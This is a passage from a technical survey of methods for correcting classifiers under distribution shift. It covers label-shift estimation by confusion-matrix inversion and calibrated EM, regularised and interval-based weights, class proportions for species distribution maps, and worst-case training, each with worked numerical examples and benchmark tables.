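| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroups, comp vs talk | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Newsgroups, comp vs sci | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Haberman, feature 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Haberman, feature 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Haberman, component | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
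| Blood, feature 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Ringnorm, component | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In telling computer posts from talk posts, the error fell from 0.34 with kernel mean matching to 0.11 with Segovia-Martín and colleagues' procedure. The second set of weights accounts for only about a quarter of this improvement, although they attribute their improvement over kernel mean matching to it. At D = 1, where the test weights are all 1, the error was already 0.17, so the rest came from other parts of the procedure, such as the classifier and its margins. The second set of weights made a larger difference on Haberman, where it reduced the error for feature 1 from 0.39 to 0.28.

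The losses were small, at 0.01 or 0.02, and relative weighting had the lowest error in all four, tied with importance weighting and flattening on Haberman's feature 3. Blood and Haberman are also weak tests. About three quarters of the examples in each have the same label, so a classifier that always predicted that label would be wrong only about a quarter of the time on the full data. The artificial shifts change that share, but with errors near 30%, it is unclear how much any of the methods learned. The comparison on these data sets also lacks an unweighted classifier, so it doesn't test whether correcting for the shift was better than ignoring it.

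The rule for choosing D gave results within 0.02 of those from the best of ten values in every scenario. However, with 0–1 loss, setting D = 100 did at least as well in all 21. These results count wrong labels, which do not depend directly on confidence, so they do not show whether such a high D would give useful probabilities.

### Noisy labels and larger data sets

Mazuelas and Álvarez apply minimax risk classifiers to boosting, which combines many simple rules, such as small decision trees, into one classifier. The rules serve as the features. Their guarantee still holds when some training labels are wrong, so that p(y|x) differs between training and test while p(x) stays the same.

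Each feature is the label, which is −1 or 1, times a rule's output, which lies between −1 and 1. A wrong label changes this product by at most 2, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, no feature's average moves by more than 0.1. The bound on the extra error is the sum of this movement, the sampling error and the margin, multiplied by the distance between the fitted weights and those from unlimited clean data. The bound holds even if an adversary chose which labels are wrong. But the term for wrong labels does not shrink with more data, and the analyst rarely knows how many labels are wrong.

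The computation needed for training has been another obstacle. With 0–1 loss and free input frequencies, the linear program has one constraint for every combination of a training example and a non-empty set of labels. For 60,000 examples and ten classes, that is about 61 million constraints. In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025) start with a few constraints and features, solve the small problem, add the constraints that the solution violates most, and repeat. To find the worst violation for an example, the algorithm sorts the labels by score and adds them to a set one at a time, so it does not have to check every set.

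On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the training time from about 50 hours to 42 minutes. On CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, the new algorithm finished in 27 hours, while the earlier methods could not produce a solution within the time and memory limits.

These experiments assumed no shift, and the speedup does not carry over directly to double weighting. Double weighting fixes the inputs at the test sample, so its objective is an average that ordinary stochastic gradient methods can already handle. Its bottleneck is more likely to be kernel matching, which compares every pair of inputs. The kernel matrix has 4 million entries with 1,000 training and 1,000 test inputs, as in the newsgroup experiments, and would have 14.4 billion with 60,000 of each.

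## Estimating new class proportions under label shift

Under label shift, the ratio of test to training probability depends only on the label, so a problem with ten classes needs ten weights, w(y) = p_te(y)/p_tr(y), however complicated the inputs are. The analyst can estimate these weights from unlabelled test inputs and use them to correct an existing classifier without refitting it.

### Correcting the predictions

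By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(y|x)p(x)/p(y) in both populations. Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so we can equate the two versions and solve for the test probabilities:

p_te(y|x) = w(y) p_tr(y|x) × p_tr(x)/p_te(x).

The last factor is the same for every label. It cancels when we make the probabilities sum to one, which leaves

p_te(y|x) = w(y) p_tr(y|x) / Σ_j w(j) p_tr(j|x).

The correction multiplies each predicted class probability by the class's new proportion divided by its old one, then renormalises. In the flu example, the weights of 4 for flu and 0.84 for everyone else raise the predicted probability that a patient with a cough has flu from 30% to 67%.

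With two labels, the correction adds ln(w(1)/w(0)), here 1.56, to the log odds. This works because the correction is applied after fitting, when the intercept can no longer cancel it as it would a new default chosen before fitting.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If health statistics give the real share of sick people, the analyst can adjust the classifier's outputs with the formula alone.

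### Inverting the confusion matrix

Without such statistics, the analyst could count the predicted labels among the test inputs, but the count would include the classifier's mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* describes a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Because its predictions still reflect the lower rate in training, it probably misses some cases, so the true share may be higher.

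The paper's method uses the classifier's error rates to correct the count. The predicted label ŷ depends only on x, so if p(x|y) stays the same, p(ŷ|y) does too. For each predicted label i,

p_te(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p_tr(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j).

The analyst estimates the left side from unlabelled test inputs. The joint probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix, which the analyst estimates from labelled training data held out from fitting. These moment constraints give as many equations as unknowns, so the analyst doesn't need a default distribution to choose among solutions.

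Take again the case with training proportions of 0.5, p(x=1|y=1) = 0.8, p(x=1|y=0) = 0.2 and 62% of test inputs at x = 1. If the classifier predicts label 1 whenever x = 1, the equations are

0.4w(1) + 0.1w(0) = 0.62 and 0.1w(1) + 0.4w(0) = 0.38.

The solution is w(1) = 1.4 and w(0) = 0.6, so the new proportion of label 1 is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70.

A biased classifier gives the same estimate. Suppose the classifier also assigns label 1 to a random half of the inputs with x = 0. It then predicts label 1 for 90% of positives, 60% of negatives and 81% of test inputs, and solving 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.81 again gives r = 0.70. With 1,000 test inputs and an exact confusion matrix, the bias raises the standard error of the estimate from 0.026 to 0.041.

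The method requires an invertible matrix, so no class's pattern of predictions can be a combination of the other classes' patterns. Every class in the test population must also occur in training. If the classifier never predicts some rare class, the analyst can average predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted labels, or merge classes.

With n held-out labelled examples, m test inputs and k classes, the paper bounds the squared error in the weights by a constant times

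(1/σ²)(‖w‖² ln n/n + k ln m/m),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It is 0.30 for the original classifier and 0.13 for the biased one. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the smallest class proportion in training, so a rare class limits precision however good the classifier is. The paper therefore recommends balanced training data when the analyst can choose the examples.

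The same equations provide a test for shift. If label shift holds and the matrix is invertible, the class proportions have changed exactly when the distribution of predicted labels has. The analyst can therefore compare predicted labels in the two samples instead of high-dimensional inputs. On MNIST, with half the images of 5s removed from the training data, this test detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images themselves. A positive result shows that the inputs have changed but does not identify the cause.

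### Regularised weights

Small samples can make the inverse unstable. The error bound above applies only if n exceeds 80 ln n/σ², which is about 8,000 examples in the worked case. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoid this minimum by penalising large changes. They write the weights as w = 1 + θ, so θ = 0 means no shift, and choose the θ̂ that minimises

‖Ĉθ − (q̂ − Ĉ1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖.

Here Ĉ is the estimated confusion matrix, q̂ contains the proportion of test examples predicted to have each label, 1 is a vector of ones and Δ bounds the error in Ĉ. The final weights are 1 + λθ̂, with λ between 0 and 1. In the worked case, setting λ = 0.5 without the penalty would give weights of 1.2 and 0.8. The penalty and a λ below 1 both pull the estimate towards the training proportions, much as margins pull a maximum-entropy fit towards its default.

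The analyst then trains a classifier on the weighted examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, its test loss exceeds the best available classifier's by at most

ε_train + (1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λε_weights.

The term ε_train would remain even with perfect weights. It is twice the Rademacher complexity of the weighted losses, a measure of how well the set of classifiers can fit random noise, plus a sampling error of at most

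2w_max ln(2/δ)/n + √(2E[w²] ln(2/δ)/n),

where n is now the number of examples used to train the final classifier. In the worked case, the average squared weight E[w²] is only 1.16, so uneven weights cost little.

The term (1 − λ)‖θ‖ is the price of leaving part of the shift uncorrected. The term λε_weights is the price of trusting estimated weights. With h held-out examples and m test inputs, ε_weights is of order

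(1/σ)(‖θ‖√(ln(k/δ)/h) + √(ln(1/δ)/h) + √(ln(1/δ)/m)).

The bound is linear in λ, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. Ignoring logarithms, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues recommend full correction once m reaches 1/(θ_max²(σ − 1/√n_tr)²), where θ_max is the largest shift the analyst expects and n_tr is the total number of training examples. In the worked case, with 1,000 training examples and θ_max set to the true size of the shift, this threshold is only about 43 test inputs.

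Their experiments support correcting more gradually as the number of test inputs grows. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images and five rare digits, ignoring the weights worked best with very few test inputs, partial correction with 10 to 500, and full correction with more than 1,000. They also report cases in which an unweighted classifier beat both weighting methods. Weights may have little effect on very flexible networks, which is a reason to correct the outputs by Bayes' rule instead of retraining.

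### Maximising the likelihood

Saerens and colleagues estimate the proportions with expectation–maximisation (EM), an iterative way to maximise a likelihood:

1. Start with the training proportions.
2. Correct the prediction for every test input by Bayes' rule, using the current proportions.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

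In the worked case, the first average uses the original predictions, so it is 0.572, the share that covariate shift implies. The table shows how the estimate and the corrected predictions then change.

| Updates | Share with y = 1 | Prediction when x = 1 | Prediction when x = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
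| 10 | 0.697 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Stopping early therefore gives an answer between those of covariate shift and label shift.

Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* shows that any local maximum is also a global one, because the log-likelihood is concave. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is Σ_i ln Σ_y w(y)p_tr(y|x_i), a sum of logarithms of linear functions of w.

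The likelihood also gives a test for changed proportions. If the proportions have not changed, twice the gain in log-likelihood over the training proportions follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples. In the worked case, with 1,000 test inputs, this value is 58, above the 1% threshold of 6.6.

Saerens and colleagues tried both estimators on Ringnorm, an artificial problem with two classes and 20 inputs. They trained ten small neural networks on balanced data and tested each on samples of 1,000.

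| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

The likelihood-ratio test detected every shift in all ten runs and raised no false alarms at 50%. Both methods gave estimates too close to 50%, especially the confusion-matrix method. Its correction was probably too small because Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix from the training data, on which a network usually looks more accurate than it is. Estimating the matrix from held-out data would avoid this bias.

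### Why the likelihood needs calibration

Suppose the classifier in the worked case is overconfident and gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The likelihood then peaks at r = 0.63, where 0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.62. More test inputs would not move the peak towards 0.70. The confusion-matrix method still gives 0.70, because the predicted labels and their error rates are unchanged.

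Modern neural networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling is a common remedy that divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* finds that the rescaled probabilities can still be too high on average for some classes and too low for others. The paper's bias-corrected version adds an intercept for each class, which makes the average prediction for that class match its share of the held-out data. This is a small maximum-entropy fit with the network's scores and the class labels as features.

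The paper compared EM with the two confusion-matrix methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The test proportions were random, with either severe or mild departures from equal shares. The table shows the median squared error in the weights. Both confusion-matrix methods here average probabilities instead of counting predicted labels.

| Data and shift | Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix | Regularised |
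| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, severe | None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10, severe | Temperature | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10, severe | Bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100, severe | None | 1.72 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100, severe | Temperature | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, severe | Bias-corrected | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | Bias-corrected | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.073 |

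Without calibration, EM was the worst choice on both data sets. With bias-corrected calibration, EM had by far the lowest error under severe shift, but regularised weights were slightly better under mild shift on CIFAR-100. In a test on eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%. With 500 held-out and 500 test images, EM improved accuracy by 2.0 percentage points without calibration and 3.8 with bias-corrected calibration.

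The analyst also has to choose how to estimate the old class proportions in the denominator of the weights. The paper recommends the classifier's average held-out prediction instead of the share of labels, and proves that only this choice makes EM return the original proportions when there is no shift. A 2026 comparison, described below, found that the share of labels worked better. With bias-corrected calibration the choice should hardly matter, because the intercepts make the two estimates agree.

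Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), explain why calibrated EM does better than the confusion-matrix method. Both methods look for weights that make a summary of the training inputs match the same summary of the test inputs. The confusion-matrix method summarizes each input by its predicted label, while EM, which maximizes the likelihood, uses the predicted probabilities of all the classes. Building a confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration, because it replaces each prediction with the label frequencies among all examples that received the same predicted label.

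Suppose a medical test can be strongly positive, weakly positive, weakly negative or strongly negative, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) for sick people and the reverse for healthy people. If the analyst records only positive or negative, the error rates are the same as in the worked case. When the true share of sick people is 70%, estimating it from this coarse record takes about 21% more test inputs than estimating it from the full record with the same precision. When the share is 95%, it takes 69% more.

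Garg and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood converges to the correct weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs with the same list of predicted probabilities, the labels occur in those proportions. A calibrated classifier can still ignore much of the information in x. The error in the weights has two parts. The first shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of test inputs, and the second is proportional to the calibration error, which more test inputs do not reduce.

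In their experiments, calibrated maximum likelihood had a mean squared error two to ten times lower than the alternatives, depending on the shift. When they gave it only the information in the confusion matrix, it did about as well as inverting the matrix. Its advantage therefore comes from using finer-grained predictions, not from the likelihood objective.

### How much data the correction needs

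A point estimate of the new class proportions can look more certain than it is. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) tested estimated weights in conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. With 100 examples from each population, the sets contained the true label less often than the intended 90%.

They replace the point estimate with a region. The analyst puts a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each test share, then keeps all non-negative weights that satisfy

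C_high w ≥ q_low and C_low w ≤ q_high.

Linear programming finds the lowest and highest value of each weight. In the worked case, with margins of 0.02 for the matrix entries and 0.03 for the test shares, the new proportion lies between 0.58 and 0.82. Treating the matrix as exact would give a range of 0.65 to 0.75, which is much too narrow.

Li and colleagues prove that the region contains the true weights with at least the stated probability at any sample size. They also prove that its intervals are never wider than those from ordinary interval elimination, an earlier method that solves the equations with intervals in place of numbers. With two classes, the intervals may be only slightly narrower. Here, the weight for label 0 ranges from 0.37 to 0.83, compared with 0.36 to 0.87 from interval elimination.

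Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, ask how well any method could do. They consider two classes with smooth input densities and measure the excess error rate over the best possible classifier. With n_tr labelled training examples and n_te unlabelled test inputs, the lowest worst-case excess is of order

max(n_tr^(−2a/(2a+d)), 1/n_te)^((1+b)/2).

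The number of input variables is d, a measures the smoothness of the densities, and b is larger when fewer inputs have probabilities near 50%. If the test examples have labels, n_tr + n_te replaces n_tr in the formula.

The 1/n_te term comes from estimating the new class proportion, and it has the same order with or without labels. Unlabelled inputs can therefore replace labelled ones for estimating the proportion, but not for learning what each class looks like, which is the source of the other term.

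Suppose d = 4 and a = b = 1, and ignore constants. With a million training examples, the first term is 0.01, so about 100 test inputs are enough, and labelling them would hardly help. With only 1,000 training examples and a million test inputs, the excess is 0.1 without test labels and 0.01 with them. Maity and colleagues show that the confusion-matrix approach reaches the optimal rate without test labels if both classes are reasonably common in both populations.

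### Newer estimators

Wen, Betken and Hang (2023), in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, match class proportions instead of inputs. They look for weights that satisfy

p_tr(y) = the test average of p_tr(y|x)/Σ_j w(j)p_tr(j|x)

for every label. In the worked case, weights of 1.4 and 0.6 give 0.62 × 0.8/1.24 + 0.38 × 0.2/0.76 = 0.5, as required. Multiplying both sides by w(y) turns this into the condition for EM to stop. With the same predicted probabilities and positive weights, the two methods therefore solve the same equations. Wen and colleagues report lower errors than existing likelihood methods, but the improvement probably comes from how they estimate the probabilities or solve the equations.

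In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the labels of the most confident predictions. They then take the remaining inputs in order of confidence, correct each prediction with the proportions counted so far, and add its most likely label to the count. Finally, they correct and recount every prediction. The table shows their mean squared errors, in thousandths, in the weights on CIFAR-10 under severe shift with 2,500 held-out images.

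| Calibration | Regularised | EM | Incremental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Bias-corrected | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Separate scale and intercept for each class | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Simply counting predicted labels gave an error of 50. The incremental method had the lowest errors after good calibration, but it relies on an accurate classifier. In the worked case, it would return 62% regardless of the number of test inputs, because label 0 remains more likely whenever x = 0, even after the correction. The method therefore counts all those inputs as zeros, although 37% of them are ones.

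Zhang and colleagues also found that better estimates did not always produce better classifiers. Under severe shift, correcting the predictions slightly raised accuracy but clearly lowered average recall, the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. Recall can fall even when the probabilities are right, because choosing the most likely label minimises total errors, which favours common classes. An analyst who cares equally about every class should choose labels by a different rule.

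These benchmarks cover a narrow range of problems. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) notes that most tests have used fairly small data sets and rarely imbalanced training data, and proposes an estimator that updates after each new input. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) allows for a class that never occurs in training. In simulations, its method gives consistent estimates with confidence intervals, while an earlier method, PULSE, is biased. These results depend on a statistical model that the analyst has to assume.

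### When the classes themselves change

All these estimators treat any change in the inputs as a change in the class proportions. Suppose the share of positives stays at 50%, but p(x=1|y=1) rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and p(x=1|y=0) from 0.2 to 0.34, perhaps because a new machine gives more positive readings. Again 62% of test inputs have x = 1, so both main methods estimate 70% positives, and the correction makes the predictions worse.

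| | Before correction | After correction | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of y = 1 when x = 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Probability of y = 1 when x = 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues extend their bound to this situation by adding 2(1 + λ) times the expected value of |1 − p_tr(x|y)/p_te(x|y)| under the test distribution. In this example, with full correction, the extra term is 0.96, so the bound is almost useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. More data would not reduce that term.

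With two classes and a yes-or-no prediction, any test share of predicted positives between 20% and 80% fits label shift perfectly, so the data can reveal a violation of label shift only when the share falls outside that range. If only 10% of a large test sample had x = 1, for example, the estimated weight for label 1 would be negative. Analysts usually set negative weights to zero, which is sensible for a small sampling error but discards evidence of a violation when the value is far below zero. In Li and colleagues' method, the corresponding sign is that no weights satisfy the constraints.

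Finer summaries of the inputs can make it easier to detect when the label shift assumption fails. In the medical test with four results, suppose that a new machine turned many strong positives into weak ones, so that 25% of results were strongly positive and 37% weakly positive. With 62% positives in total, the confusion matrix would still give an estimated share of 70%. The four separate results would reveal the change, because no mixture of the two original classes has more than 30% weakly positive results.

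*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proposes a general version of this check. The analyst weights the training inputs by the estimated w(y) and compares their average kernel features with those of the test inputs. A gap much larger than sampling error means label shift describes the data poorly. Disagreement between EM and the confusion-matrix method is another warning, although poor calibration can also cause it.

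*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that confusion-matrix correction lowered macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average, when images came both from a different scanner and from populations with different class proportions. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight, so part of the loss arises because the correction favours common classes. The paper also attributes the loss to unreliable estimates of the class proportions, since the classifier's error rates on the new scanner no longer matched those in the confusion matrix.

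## Choosing class proportions when they cannot be estimated

A hospital may need a flu classifier before an outbreak begins, when it has no test inputs for estimating the new class proportions. Even with plenty of test inputs, the methods of the last section fail if one class has no labelled training examples. In both cases the analyst has to choose the proportions.

Under label shift, a classifier's average loss within each class stays fixed, so its overall loss is a linear function of the test proportions, as Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021) note in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*. Its highest possible overall loss is therefore its average loss on its worst class. In the flu example, 80% of people with flu and 10% of everyone else have a cough, and 5% of the training patients have flu. The table gives the log loss, in bits, of classifiers that use these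 cough rates but assume different shares of flu.

| Assumed share of flu | Probability of flu given a cough | Loss if 5% have flu | Loss if 20% have flu | Highest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (training proportions) | 30% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 2.69 |
| 50% (equal proportions) | 89% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 52% (worst case) | 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Keeping the training proportions works best if the share of patients with flu stays at 5%, but the loss is very high if most patients turn out to have flu. Equal proportions come close to minimizing the worst-case loss here, but they nearly triple the loss if the share doesn't change.

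Another option is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the class proportions. Without test inputs, the prior affects the prediction for a single patient only through its mean, so the analyst might as well assume the mean proportions. The prior becomes useful once a few test inputs are available.

### Equal proportions and joint entropy

Analysts often rebalance their training data to equal class proportions, a choice that *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) describes as supposedly the least biased. Maximum entropy gives different proportions when it is applied to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, as *Generative and Discriminative Learning with Unknown Labeling Bias* (Phillips and Dudík, 2008) does when the class proportions are unknown.

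Suppose the analyst knows p(x|y) for every class, and let H_y be its entropy. The joint entropy for class proportions π is

H(x,y) = −Σ_y π_y ln π_y + Σ_y π_y H_y.

Equal proportions maximise only the first term. Maximising the whole expression, with a Lagrange multiplier to make the proportions sum to one, gives π_y ∝ exp(H_y).

If the inputs of class A are spread evenly over two values and those of class B over eight, their entropies are ln 2 and ln 8, and the maximum-entropy class proportions are 2/10 and 8/10. Each of the ten possible pairs of input and label then has probability 1/10, so the log loss for forecasting the pair is 3.32 bits whatever the true proportions are. With equal proportions, each pair has probability 1/4 in class A and 1/16 in class B. The loss is then 2 bits on class A and 4 bits on class B, so the worst-case loss is 4 bits instead of 3.32.

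This protection covers the loss from predicting the input and the label together. A classifier sees the input and predicts only the label, and for that task the entropy weights can be worse than equal weights. Suppose class A's two values are also among class B's eight. At those two values, the predicted probability of A is 1/2 with the entropy weights and 4/5 with equal weights. The worst-case label loss is then 1 bit with the entropy weights and 0.58 bits with equal weights. Assuming that 40% of examples belong to class A gives the lowest possible worst-case loss, 0.46 bits.

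The entropy weights also depend on how finely the analyst records the inputs. If each of class A's two values came in four equally common varieties, and the analyst began to record them, A's entropy would rise to ln 8 even though the population had not changed. The general formula of Phillips and Dudík avoids this:

π_y ∝ q0(y) exp(−D(p_y‖p_X)).

Here q0(y) is the default for the class proportions, p_y is the fitted distribution of inputs in class y, and p_X is the distribution of all inputs, labelled and unlabelled. Dividing the inputs into finer varieties does not change the relative entropy if those varieties occur in the same proportions in every class. If p_X is uniform over the recorded inputs and q0(y) is the same for every class, the formula reduces to exp(H_y).

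### When one class has no labels

Species maps are the main application. Museum records contain no absences, so there is no confusion matrix to invert. The data give only an upper bound on the prevalence, the share of sites where the species is present. For example, if some kind of site is five times as common among the records as among all surveyed sites, the prevalence cannot exceed 20%.

Phillips and Dudík fit p(x|y=1) by ordinary maximum entropy. They place no constraints on the absences, whose fitted distribution is therefore p_X. With M equally weighted sites, the formula becomes

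p(1|x) = q0(1) p_1(x) exp(H) / (q0(0) + q0(1) p_1(x) exp(H)),

where H is the entropy of p_1. A site with the typical probability, exp(−H), gets exactly the default prevalence as its prediction.

Suppose there are 1,000 sites and the default prevalence is 50%. The table compares this rule with plain weighting, which sets the prevalence to the default.

| Sites over which the species is evenly spread | Prevalence, entropy weighting | Prediction at those sites, entropy weighting | Prediction at those sites, plain weighting |
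| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 500 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Entropy weighting assumes that species with a narrower range of habitats are rarer. This is often sensible, but some of these species are abundant where they live.

The input distribution of this generative model is a mixture of p_1 and p_X, which generally differs from the observed p_X. The discriminative model of Phillips and Dudík corrects this by adding the constraint p(x) = p_X(x). With the input distribution fixed, the joint game becomes a game about labels, and its solution minimises the worst-case conditional log loss, measured relative to the default.

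The other constraints require the average of each feature within class y to lie within β_yj of μ_yj, its average among the labelled examples of that class. Multiplying such a constraint by p(y) makes it linear in the joint probabilities, and the usual Lagrangian argument then gives

p(y|x) ∝ q0(y) exp(Σ_j [λ_yj (f_j(x) − μ_yj) + β_yj|λ_yj|]).

This is a logistic model whose intercept depends on the other weights, so the intercept cannot undo the default prevalence as a free intercept would in ordinary logistic regression. When the data contain only presences, the weights for absences are zero, and the objective is the same as for penalised logistic regression that separates presences from unlabelled sites. At a site whose features equal the presence averages, the model predicts the default prevalence, or slightly more because of the margins.

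### The test on species data

Phillips and Dudík used the same 226 species, presence records and planned surveys as the tests of corrections for uneven sampling. They used target-group sites as unlabelled inputs and measured log loss on the surveys. They varied the default prevalence and compared entropy weighting with plain weighting by the same default. Two other baselines used the true test prevalence. One predicted that prevalence at every site, and the other was a maximum-entropy model weighted by it.

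Entropy weighting had a lower average log loss than plain weighting when all species shared one default. It was also less sensitive to the choice of default, especially for rare species, but this is partly an effect of scale. If exp(−D) is 0.1 for some species, raising the assumed prevalence from 1% to 5% means raising the default from about 9% to 34%, so the same range of good prevalences covers a wider range of defaults. The lower log loss is better evidence for entropy weighting, because it shows that adjusting for each species' range of habitats helps.

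Reweighting changes the probabilities but not the ranking of sites, so both weightings had the same average AUC, 0.758. The discriminative model's AUC was between 0.745 and 0.757, depending on the default. Phillips and Dudík could not explain why its log loss was poor for the more common species. The discriminative model therefore did not perform best, even though it was the one with a guarantee for the loss they measured.

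### A Dirichlet prior for small test samples

Suppose ten patients arrive and four have a cough. Under label shift, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the share with flu is 43%, but its standard error is 22 percentage points. A Dirichlet prior makes the estimate less variable by adding imaginary patients to the count.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, give the update. At each step of expectation–maximisation, the analyst adds up the predicted probabilities of class y over the test inputs to get an expected count N_y, then sets

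π_y = (N_y + α_y − 1) / Σ_k (N_k + α_k − 1).

Setting every α to 1 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. Under the training proportions, each patient with a cough in the example has a 29.6% chance of flu and each of the others has a 1.2% chance, so the expected number of flu cases is 4 × 0.296 + 6 × 0.012, or about 1.25. The table shows the first update and the final estimate for three priors.

| Prior | Imaginary patients with and without flu | First update | Final estimate |
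| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (every α = 1) | 0 and 0 | 1.25/10 = 13% | 43% |
| Centred on equal proportions (every α = 3) | 2 and 2 | 3.25/14 = 23% | 46% |
| Centred on training proportions | 1 and 19 | 2.25/30 = 8% | 10% |

With ten patients the answer depends mostly on the prior. With 1,000, the twenty imaginary patients would hardly matter.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, by Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), shows that a prior centred on the wrong proportions can lower accuracy. They set every α to 3, which favours equal proportions, and estimated the proportions from a confusion matrix of averaged probabilities. When the test classes were equally common, the prior raised accuracy on the photo collection ImageNet from 35.9% to 36.6%, but lowered it on Places365, a collection of scenes, from 28.5% to 27.7%. When the Places365 test classes were very uneven, the prior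 lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 73.3%.

Sipka and colleagues advise against estimating the proportions from an extremely small sample, but what counts as extremely small depends on the problem. For example, they raised the accuracy of a classifier of 10,000 plant species from 38.0% to 41.4% with only 2,072 test images and no Dirichlet prior.

### Training for the worst proportions

An analyst with no test inputs can instead train one model to cope with a whole set of proportions. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, choose the model parameters θ that minimise

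the maximum of Σ_y π_y L_y(θ) over all π with D(π‖p_tr) ≤ r,

where L_y is the average training loss on class y and p_tr stands for the training proportions. For a fixed model, the worst π is a Gibbs distribution, proportional to p_tr(y) exp(L_y/τ), with a smaller τ for a larger radius r. The training proportions serve as its default and the class losses as its feature. In the flu example, a radius of 0.1 covers shares of flu up to 17%, and a radius of 0.14 just reaches 20%.

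The AdvShift algorithm alternates between updating the model on examples weighted by π_y/p_tr(y) and raising π for the classes with high loss. If π leaves the allowed set, the algorithm pulls it back towards the training proportions.

A model's training loss under any π in the set is at most the maximum in the objective. The theorem about AdvShift guarantees only that, under smoothness and boundedness conditions, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of a smoothed worst-case objective has norm at most ε after on the order of ε⁻⁸ steps. Halving ε may therefore take 256 times as many steps. A small gradient does not imply a low loss for a neural network, and the theorem does not cover new examples.

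On ImageNet, an ordinary network had an average error of about 24%, but its error on some classes was near 80%. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvShift under the worst class proportions within a given distance, and it reduced the error by about 8 percentage points on the training images and about 2.5 on the validation images. A radius of 0.1 worked best. Larger radii made training unstable, and the radius used in training did not predict how robust the model would be.

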